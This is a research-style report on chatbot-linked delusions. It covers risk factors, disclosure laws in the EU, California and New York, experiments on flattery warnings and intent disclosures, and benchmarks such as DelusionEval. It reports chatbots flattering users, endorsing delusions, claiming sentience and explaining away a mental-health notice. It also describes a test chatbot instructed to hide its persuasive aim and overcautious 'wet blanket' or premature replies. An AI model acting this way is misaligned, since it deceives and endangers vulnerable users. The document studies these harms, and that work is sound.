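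The best-supported claim is that chatbots can worsen existing delusions. The evidence includes the amplifier cases, the Danish patients whose delusions deepened, and chat logs that show the chatbot agreeing with the user. Even so, *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even exacerbate it. Strict proof is indeed lacking, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without the chatbot. But requiring such proof before cautioning someone who already has delusions seems too demanding.

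Heavy use may instead be an early symptom, a possibility that is harder to test and easy to underrate. Many people have months or years of milder symptoms before a first psychotic episode, often in adolescence or early adulthood. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that AI use is also heaviest at those ages. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and has a lot to say, and a chatbot may be the only one available to talk to at night. Buck and Maheux found that high-risk young adults use chatbots more often, but this would be true whether the symptoms lead to frequent use or frequent use produces the symptoms. A survey taken at a single moment cannot tell which is right.

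The three accounts can also be true of the same person. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies an old psychiatric model in which psychosis appears when stress exceeds a threshold that is lower in more vulnerable people. For example, a man who is sleeping badly might turn to a chatbot, stay up later because of it, and see less of the friends who might have contradicted him. The chatbot would then be one of several causes, and its contribution would vary from person to person. The model is plausible, but Hudon and Stip offer it as a starting point for research and have no data of their own.

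### Who seems to be at risk

A factor common among harmed users may be just as common among everyone else, so the evidence for most suspected risk factors is weaker than it looks.

| Suspected risk factor | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing psychosis or bipolar disorder | Patients in Denmark and Tennessee whose symptoms worsened | Both studies looked only at psychiatric patients |
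| Early psychosis | More first episodes among harmed patients than in the Vanderbilt comparison groups | Small groups, and clinicians may question new patients more closely |
| Lost sleep, stimulants or other drugs | Single cases | Each can bring on psychosis or mania without a chatbot |
| Very frequent use | Higher risk scores in Buck and Maheux's survey | Frequent use may be a result of the symptoms |
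| Loneliness, past trauma, odd beliefs, use alone at night | Hudon and Stip propose them | No study of harmed users has compared them with unharmed ones |

Men made up 68% of the harmed Vanderbilt patients but 88% of the patients who used AI harmlessly, so the first figure is not evidence that men are at greater risk. Youth is not a reliable guide to risk either. Half of the harmed Vanderbilt patients were 28 or older, and the median age in the Human Line reports was 35, so a warning aimed only at teenagers would miss most of the known cases.

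### What a warning can say about risk

The evidence supports three claims today, provided that the wording stays close to it.

- **"Some people's delusions have grown worse while a chatbot agreed with them, including people who had never had psychosis before."** The logs and hospital records document this, and the sentence does not say that the chatbot was the cause.
- **"If you have had psychosis or mania, or you have almost stopped sleeping, take extra care."** Østergaard already advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The part about sleep rests on single cases, but the advice costs the reader very little.
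- **"In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 7 in 10,000 weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania."** The words "possible signs" have to stay, and so does the date. A public advisory has room for this, but a line under a chat window probably doesn't.

Three other claims would go beyond the evidence.

- **"Chatbots have made half a million people psychotic."** No study has measured how many people chatbots harm, and OpenAI's count includes false alarms and people who would have been ill anyway.
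- **"Chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people."** The three catalyst cases from Vanderbilt are a reason to investigate, but the raters had only clinical notes to go on and could easily have missed earlier symptoms.
- **"You are safe if you have no history of mental illness."** Companies may find this one tempting, but at least three of the Vanderbilt patients had no record of earlier psychiatric medication, and an early illness often goes unnoticed by the person who has it.

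## Check whether required chatbot labels protect users

Several governments now require chatbots to display labels, nearly all of which tell users only that the chatbot is an AI. In experiments, such labels have not detectably changed how much a chatbot influences people. Warnings about flattery have made people a little more sceptical of the chatbot, and a notice revealing a chatbot's hidden instructions has halved the chatbot's influence.

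### What the law requires in late 2026

The table gives the main rules in Europe, California and New York.

| Rule | Required notice | Timing | Users covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The user is interacting with an AI system (no set wording) | By the first interaction | Everyone, unless the fact is already obvious | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
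| California SB 243 | The chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" | No set time for adults; at least every three hours for minors, with a reminder to take a break | Adults, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; anyone the company knows is a minor | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York companion law | The user "is not communicating with a human" | At the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours after that | All users of AI companions | The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |
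| New York S9051B, from 1 January 2027 | None; it bans certain chatbot behaviour | Throughout the conversation | Under-18s | Up to $25,000 per violation |

The European rule began to apply on 2 August 2026. It does not prescribe a particular interface (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026), so companies have considerable freedom over how noticeable the label is.

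The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* law (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts customer-service bots and video-game characters that talk only about the game. Companies must disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Neither the European nor the Californian rule clearly requires a company to disclose anything to a user who believes he has awakened an AI, because he already knows it is not a person. New York's rule has no exception for users who know this.

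The section of New York law in force, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), doesn't contain the statement that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, presents those words as part of the law, but they are from a separate State Senate bill that would have required them in large bold capitals. No other words in any of these texts would contradict a spiral persona's claim to have feelings.

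Both states have since done more than require labels to protect children. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbots from flattering a minor, claiming to be alive or implying a personal relationship. It also bars them from using personal matters that the minor mentioned in an earlier session, which would make it harder for saved memory to carry a persona from one conversation to the next. The bill's definition covers general-purpose chatbots. A policy analyst told Levy that several of the banned categories are vague, which could make the law hard to enforce.

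California's newer law, SB 1119, limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. An August version of the bill, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* page, leaves out SB 243's separate rules for minors and adds a new chapter on companion chatbots, so the three-hour reminder in the table may not last.

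New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would have made every generative AI system display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate", but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to imposing one rule on all systems, including those that produce fiction and art, and saw a possible conflict with free-speech protections. Allan Brooks had a similar notice on his screen for all 300 hours of his conversation with ChatGPT, so the required notice might not have protected users much.

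Congress is doing little to regulate AI, Levy notes, so American rules come mostly from the states. China's national rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft relied heavily on timed reminders. Shortly before the government adopted the final version, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote that the draft would require companies to show pop-ups at first use, at each new login and whenever they detected excessive use, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

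### What sycophancy does to people in a conflict

To judge a warning, we need to know how much influence it has to counteract. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured chatbots' influence in ordinary quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

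The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either justified or criticised what they had done. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

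The difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Another of the experiments tested something close to an identity label. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine being in a conflict and showed them a reply, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but an agreeable reply swayed them just as much whichever label they saw.

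### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live conversations with 2,610 people. This time everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and only the banner above the conversation varied.

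- One group saw no banner.
- One saw an identity label: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One saw a behaviour warning. After identifying the chatbot as an AI, it continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- One saw the same behaviour warning with an added sentence about the "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being" that researchers have found.

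The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, as effect sizes (d) with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Identity label | Behaviour warning | Behaviour warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
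| Wanting to use it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The behaviour warnings made people slightly more sceptical of the chatbot but did not reliably change how they judged their own conduct or what they intended to do about it. The extra sentence about harm made little difference.

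The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a warning as having no meaningful effect only if the range excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. For feeling in the right, the ranges for the two behaviour warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. For willingness to repair the conflict, the warning about harms meets the standard for no meaningful effect, but the plain behaviour warning doesn't.

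Even by the most favourable estimate, the warning about harms would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. In Cheng's live conversations, the agreeable chatbot raised people's sense of being right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the reported margin of error. The best estimate of the warning's effect, 0.09 standard deviations, would undo about a seventh of that increase, and the most favourable value in its range would undo about a third. This comparison is rough because it combines two separate experiments.

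Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and neither behaviour warning reduced that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others while doubting that it happens to them. Or the warnings may have been too weak. In Cheng's experiment on human and AI advice, agreeable replies had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. A warning that made the chatbot seem much less objective might help, but these warnings reduced its apparent objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

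### Revealing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a much larger effect with an intent disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to tell them it was trying to persuade them.

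One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions and said that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. Their banner said that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Nobody could skip the card for the first ten seconds.

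Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the identity label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. A statistical test ruled out any effect of the identity label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it correctly. But it added nothing new, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

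The intent disclosure led people to argue against the chatbot in their heads and to rate it as more manipulative and about 5 points colder. They still wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so shorter conversations do not explain the smaller effect.

The result has important limits. The experiment can't show which information on the card mattered, because the card combined several pieces. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in earlier research. Outside an experiment, some people would click past the card. And a notice that weakens persuasion in general would presumably also make a chatbot less able to talk someone out of a false belief.

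### Teaching people beforehand

Cheng and colleagues suggested another approach, **inoculation**, which is borrowed from research on misinformation. It means showing people how a misleading technique works before they encounter it, in the hope that they will recognise and resist it later.

*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) is an early study of political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produced.

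In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had high-school students read a brief text about ChatGPT and then solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Reading the text did not stop students from following the wrong suggestions, and it made them reject more of the right ones. A warning can evidently make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad.

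### Why the intent disclosure worked better

The intent disclosure removed about half of the chatbot's influence, while the warnings about flattery probably removed less than a third. Three differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The intent disclosure gave people information they couldn't have had, because the chatbot was hiding it. An identity label repeats what nearly everyone in these experiments already knew. A warning about flattery would be new to some users, but others have already heard that chatbots are agreeable.

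Participants in the two experiments also had to reconsider very different things. Those in the policy experiment rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100, so they had little to lose by changing their minds. In Ibrahim's experiment, taking the warning seriously could mean that participants had to admit they had treated a friend or partner badly. The chatbot also defended a view that many of them probably already held. People find it harder to recognise influence when someone agrees with them than when someone pushes them towards a new opinion.

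Finally, "is instructed to change your opinion" is a definite statement about the whole conversation, while "may agree with you when you are wrong" describes only a possibility. A real person arguing with her sister can't calculate how much to discount each reply, as the simulated informed user could.

The experiments differ in all these ways, as well as in their chatbots and in how prominent the notices were, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. To help find out, researchers could repeat Ibrahim's study with a banner disclosing that the chatbot was instructed to take the user's side. If that banner worked, the original warning's vague wording would be a likely reason it failed. If the new banner also failed, the main obstacle would more likely be people's reluctance to judge themselves.

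A delusional spiral resembles Ibrahim's experiment more closely than the policy experiment. The belief often concerns the user's own importance, and the chatbot agrees with it instead of arguing for something new. The chatbot usually has no secret instruction to reveal. Intent disclosures, despite their encouraging result, may therefore do little for the people in the most serious trouble, unless a company has instructed its chatbot to keep them talking.

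### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot might make some of them worse off. Their opinion paper has no trial of its own, so its value depends on its reasoning. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's interview with Campos-Castillo both set out the main steps of the argument.

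The argument starts from the well-supported premise that people who grow attached to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human. Most of the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) described real emotional closeness while remaining aware that the relationship was artificial. Their awareness is a good reason to doubt that reminders prevent attachment, but it is not by itself a reason to think that reminders do harm.

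Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might encourage the closeness the reminder is supposed to prevent, because it could lead them to confide more. People often tell a chatbot things they would hide from others because they expect it not to judge them or gossip. Confiding then strengthens their attachment, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also makes this link, based on earlier research.

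This step doesn't fit well with the first one. If users already know that the chatbot is not human, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. The reminder could still have an effect by bringing that fact to mind while someone is deciding what to share, but the argument includes no direct evidence of this.

The other possible harm is distress. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has nobody else may feel lonelier each time a notice tells her it isn't a person. In one transcript collected by Nguyen and colleagues, a user was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Apparently no notice had prompted her sadness, so the transcript shows that some users are vulnerable but doesn't show that reminders hurt them.

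Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is that a reminder could lead a suicidal user to think of joining the chatbot in its own reality. She mentions a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. One message can't show that a reminder played any part, but the harm is serious enough that companies should word reminders carefully without waiting for proof.

Identity labels did not detectably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, or how understood they felt in Ibrahim's. This makes a large backfire effect unlikely for ordinary adults in one short conversation. But the participants had only just met the chatbot and may have had plenty of other people to talk to, so the results provide little evidence about isolated users who have talked to a companion chatbot for two years.

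It is plausible but unproven that reminders harm users, and the case that they prevent attachment is no stronger. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo ask for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect less risk when the conversation is less emotional. Their objections are to the words "not human" and don't apply in the same way to a suggestion to take a break. California's reminder for minors combines the two messages, so a trial would need to test them separately.

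### What these experiments leave out

None of the experiments recruited people in a delusional spiral. Participants were members of the public or students, and the beliefs studied were about quarrels, policies and puzzles. Someone who has spent three weeks building a theory of the universe has far more to lose by accepting a warning, and sleep loss or mania may also affect how they read it.

The live conversations lasted eight turns at most, too short for any participant to see one of the reminders that New York requires every three hours. Under that rule, Brooks could have received up to about 100 reminders during his 300 hours. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it. No published trial appears to have tested reminders over weeks of use or compared different intervals.

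The experiments also did not measure clinical outcomes such as the severity of delusions, lost sleep, hospital admissions or self-harm. The closest outcome they measured was how far people felt they were in the right in a quarrel, and nobody knows whether a warning that changed this feeling would also protect someone from psychosis. The experiments that tested banners on live conversations did not include children, although the newest American laws are mainly meant for them.

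A real user can also ask the chatbot about the notice. When Eugene Torres told ChatGPT that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and vanished, the chatbot worked the message into his delusion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately withheld from their chatbot which notice each person had seen. This made the comparison fair, but their study doesn't show what happens when a persona can explain a warning away.

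## Compare the warning with a change to the chatbot

A warning leaves the chatbot as it is and relies on the user to discount some of what it writes. The company can instead change the replies by training the model further, rewriting its hidden instructions or adding software that checks each conversation.

### How OpenAI changed ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it the following week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the release to 25 April, three days earlier than Lopez does. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the flattery to its reliance on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train and instruct its models against sycophancy, have more users test updates before release, and let people choose from several default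 personalities. By early May OpenAI had also concluded that it should test a model's personality as it would any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

Restoring the earlier version did not solve the problem. Lopez's surge had begun weeks before the update, and Eugene Torres first asked ChatGPT about simulated worlds in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted in August that its chatbot had been "too agreeable" and had missed signs of delusion and emotional dependency.

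A larger change followed on 3 October 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of standards the company wrote itself. According to The Decoder, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

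OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new version, the chatbot should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress and should respect users' relationships with other people.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Early tests of this kind, such as *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), used invented conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 real conversation histories, taken from the logs of 18 of the harmed users described earlier.

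1. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages. They kept stretches in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.
2. They gave a newer model the stretch up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply.
3. They set that reply aside, put the original chatbot's reply back, and gave the model everything up to the user's next message.
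4. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each new reply showed the behaviour.

Every model therefore answers the same messages. The drawback is that no model can change how the conversation develops. A more careful chatbot might have prevented it from going that far, and the original chatbot's replies may also lead a newer model to reply in the same style.

Four of the behaviours make up the "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and mystical talk. They appeared in 86.2% of replies in the original transcripts, 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026.

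The fall from 86.2% exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers chose these stretches for being harmful. A chatbot might endorse delusions in half of its replies overall, but more often in some stretches than in others. Someone who collects only its worst stretches might find a rate near 90%. If the same chatbot answers those messages again, the rate will drop back towards half, even though the chatbot has not improved.

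The fairer comparison is between the two reruns, 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement of about 35 percentage points, with a plausible range of 28 to 42. This could be an underestimate. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the 2025 updates, and lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and saved memory, so the chatbot these users talked to may have behaved worse.

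Companies differ widely. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour, and each column uses a different set of stretches.

| Model and maker | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, rerun (OpenAI) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
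| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright, and most of its 15.6% is mystical talk. But it could still lapse badly, as when a user recalled promising to make the chatbot feel things and GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it "feel what it means to be the one who is reset". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it had no feelings. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did worse on delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models were not always better.

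Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely flattered users or claimed to be sentient, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm. A company that looked only at the first three columns would think it was one of the safest models in the table.

Small gaps between models' scores mean little, because GPT-5.1's judgements agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of about 0.51). The test also counts some ordinary kindness as sycophancy, so no company should aim for a score of zero. One reply flagged for "positive affirmation" congratulated a user on 30 days without drinking or drugs.

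### What a long history does to the replies

Moore and colleagues also added up to 400 earlier messages before the stretches of conversation. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. These stretches came from only six users, and only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two percentages cover partly different conversations. Across the wider test, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. These effects remained after the researchers allowed for how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the conversation.

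A longer conversation history can also make a chatbot more careful. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same conversation, in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Each model answered alarming messages, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication, after 0, 50 or 116 turns of that conversation. People rated the risk of each reply from 0 to 3.

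GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. When asked about consciousness, it first denied being conscious and later called itself "an emergent mind". Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro also scored high overall. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored low, and both intervened more as the history grew. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that the change of direction would not feel like a betrayal.

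The two studies seem to disagree, because GPT-5.4 did worse with a longer history in DelusionEval, while GPT-5.2 did better with one in Nicholls's study. Differences between the messages may explain this. Most of Nicholls's messages showed obvious signs of danger, and the history made the danger even clearer. DelusionEval used real users' messages, which are often ambiguous, and its longest histories were about three times as long as Nicholls's. Nicholls's study also used only one invented user and, in nearly every case, a single reply per message.

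### Caution that comes too early or too late

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models one scripted message a day for 30 days. The messages come from an imaginary user who starts with work stress and questions about online privacy, and gradually becomes psychotic.

On day 3 he wrote that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated this as a possible illness and advised him to stop using the chatbot, advice it gave on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers call this premature, because a frightened person may first need reassurance and help testing the fear. Two versions of GPT-5.1 consistently treated his messages as signs of illness from days 21 and 24 respectively, but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never identified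 the problem.

Claude Opus 4.5 advised a break on 23 days while remaining supportive, so a chatbot can be both cautious and supportive, though the raters agreed poorly about what counted as support. The script also covers only a person who becomes ill, so it can't show how often a chatbot would give the same caution needlessly to someone with an ordinary worry about privacy.

### Instructing a model to watch for delusion

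A company might try to fix these problems by giving the chatbot another hidden instruction. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with simulated users in *Lost in Delusion*. Each user appeared in two versions, both distressed but only one deluded.

Without any special instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies. Four models that anyone can download and run did so in 41–61%. When asked to assess users' distress, these four were correct about as often whether or not the user was also deluded, so the trouble was not a failure to notice distress. But OLMo-3-7B, one of the four, pointed users in crisis towards help in 37.2% of replies when they were only distressed and 8.3% when they were also deluded.

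The researchers then tried several instructions on the four weaker models. Telling a model to judge the user's distress before replying reduced harmful replies, but this benefit mostly disappeared when the user was deluded. To make a model confirm delusions less often, the researchers had to tell it to judge whether the user was deluded and then draft advice on how to respond before writing its reply.

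Even this worked unevenly, because some of the models misclassified many messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional ones. In a real product, the first error would lead it to treat many distressed users as deluded, and the second would leave most deluded users without the safeguard.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from adjusting the chatbot's replies according to a running score of delusional language. Over 34 turns, this greatly reduced the growth of such language in simulated users modelled on Reddit posters. But the same score guided the replies and measured the outcome. A language model also played the users, and it may be easier to calm than a person.

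### Whether test results apply to the product

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, a connection for programmers, rather than the app that people use. The April 2026 audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations and found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, but GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but still flattered the user nearly once per reply.

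Results also go out of date. In August 2025, GPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one on the audit's scenarios. By early October the ratio had reversed under the same model name, possibly because of OpenAI's 3 October update. A company could undo such an improvement just as quickly, and users would have no easy way to tell.

Results for more recent models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and mostly addressed this by adding hidden instructions on claude.ai. Other companies building products on these models would have to write their own instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but Anthropic says it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer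 than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger only becomes clear from context, and that it also refuses fewer harmless requests. These results come from the companies' own tests and can't be used to rank the companies against each other.

### Better replies and fewer harmed users

None of these studies measured whether users stayed well. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not make a model clinically safe, and Aquilina and colleagues say that only research with patients could show whether a kind of reply worsens psychosis. Better replies might prevent many delusions, or they might mainly lead users to switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The medical professional described by Pierre and colleagues relapsed while using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement.

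The best evidence from real people comes from Cheng's and Ibrahim's experiments on quarrels, where a warning about flattery removed at most about a third of the difference between the effects of an agreeable chatbot and a critical one. Changing the replies therefore affects people's beliefs much more than warning them about flattery does, at least over one short conversation. Nobody knows whether this holds for someone who has been delusional for three weeks.

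### Choosing a remedy

| | Warning | Change to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Those who read it; a public advisory can cover every company's chatbots | Everyone who uses the changed product, including people who ignore notices |
| Cost | Little to write or display | Training and testing, and sometimes an extra check before each reply |
| Side effects | Users may distrust good answers too | Coldness, refusals, early talk of illness, loss of a valued persona |
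| Control | Companies, lawmakers, health bodies, charities and families | Mainly the company |

A company should change the chatbot first, because it controls the replies. Warning users that the chatbot may endorse delusions is a poor substitute for making it endorse them less often. Cost is a weak excuse for not testing the chatbot, since one run of DelusionEval cost about $30 to $230 per model. Training a better model costs far more.

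The company will still need warnings for the problems that the change doesn't fix. The chatbot can give some of these itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it suggested a break. Such advice arrives at the right moment and can refer to what the user has just written, which a fixed banner can't do, but it depends on the model detecting the problem. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who would receive a notification when the user may need support. This could bring in someone from outside the conversation, provided that the user has chosen a contact while well.

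A change to the chatbot may need its own warning. The new manner can harm users who are attached to the chatbot but not deluded, as the grief over GPT-4o's replacement showed. A company that retires a persona can at least announce the date and explain what will be different.

Lawmakers can restrict what a chatbot does, as New York has for minors, even though they can't rewrite it. They could also require companies to publish test results for the app itself and repeat the tests after each update.

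A warning is usually the only remedy available to a clinic, school, charity or worried relative. It is also usually the only remedy for downloaded models, because their makers can't recall copies people already have. Such a warning should not recommend a chatbot as safe based on these tests, because the model may change within weeks, and a user who dislikes a more cautious version can paste a saved persona into another company's product.

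## Learn from warnings in other fields

The chatbot experiments on warnings followed people through one short conversation. Researchers in older fields have put warnings on real cigarette packs and gambling sites and recorded what people did next. The most successful warnings changed the behaviour of roughly 1% to 6% of the people who saw them.

### Cigarette packs

In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues asked 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to bring in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks. Staff stuck a warning on each pack. Half the smokers got a text warning on the side, like the one American packs already carried. The other half got a picture of a smoking-related harm, with text, across the top half of the front and back.

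In the picture group, 40% of smokers tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group, a difference of about one smoker in 17. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. These results were self-reported. The picture warnings were also bigger, better placed and differently worded, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference.

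Other trials had mixed results. In a three-week trial of 1,029 adults, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025) also found more quitting behaviour with graphic warnings (*Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*). A three-month trial from San Diego in 2021, cited in Tech Policy Press' *State mandated social media warning labels open new front*, recruited smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic warnings made cigarettes less appealing to them, but the trial found no clear change in how much they smoked.

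*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in total. The table shows how much more of each reaction picture warnings produced than text warnings, as effect sizes (d).

| Reaction | Pictures compared with text |
|---|---|
| The warning grabs attention | 0.79 |
| People remember its words | −0.03 |
| People think about the harms | 1.70 |
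| Fear or disgust | 0.54 |
| Irritation at the warning | 0.50 |
| Belief that smoking will probably harm them | 0.02 |
| Confidence that they can quit | 0.01 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 |

In nearly all of these experiments, people answered questions right after briefly seeing a warning, and only one experiment measured behaviour. The figure of 1.70 comes from just three sets of results, which differed widely.

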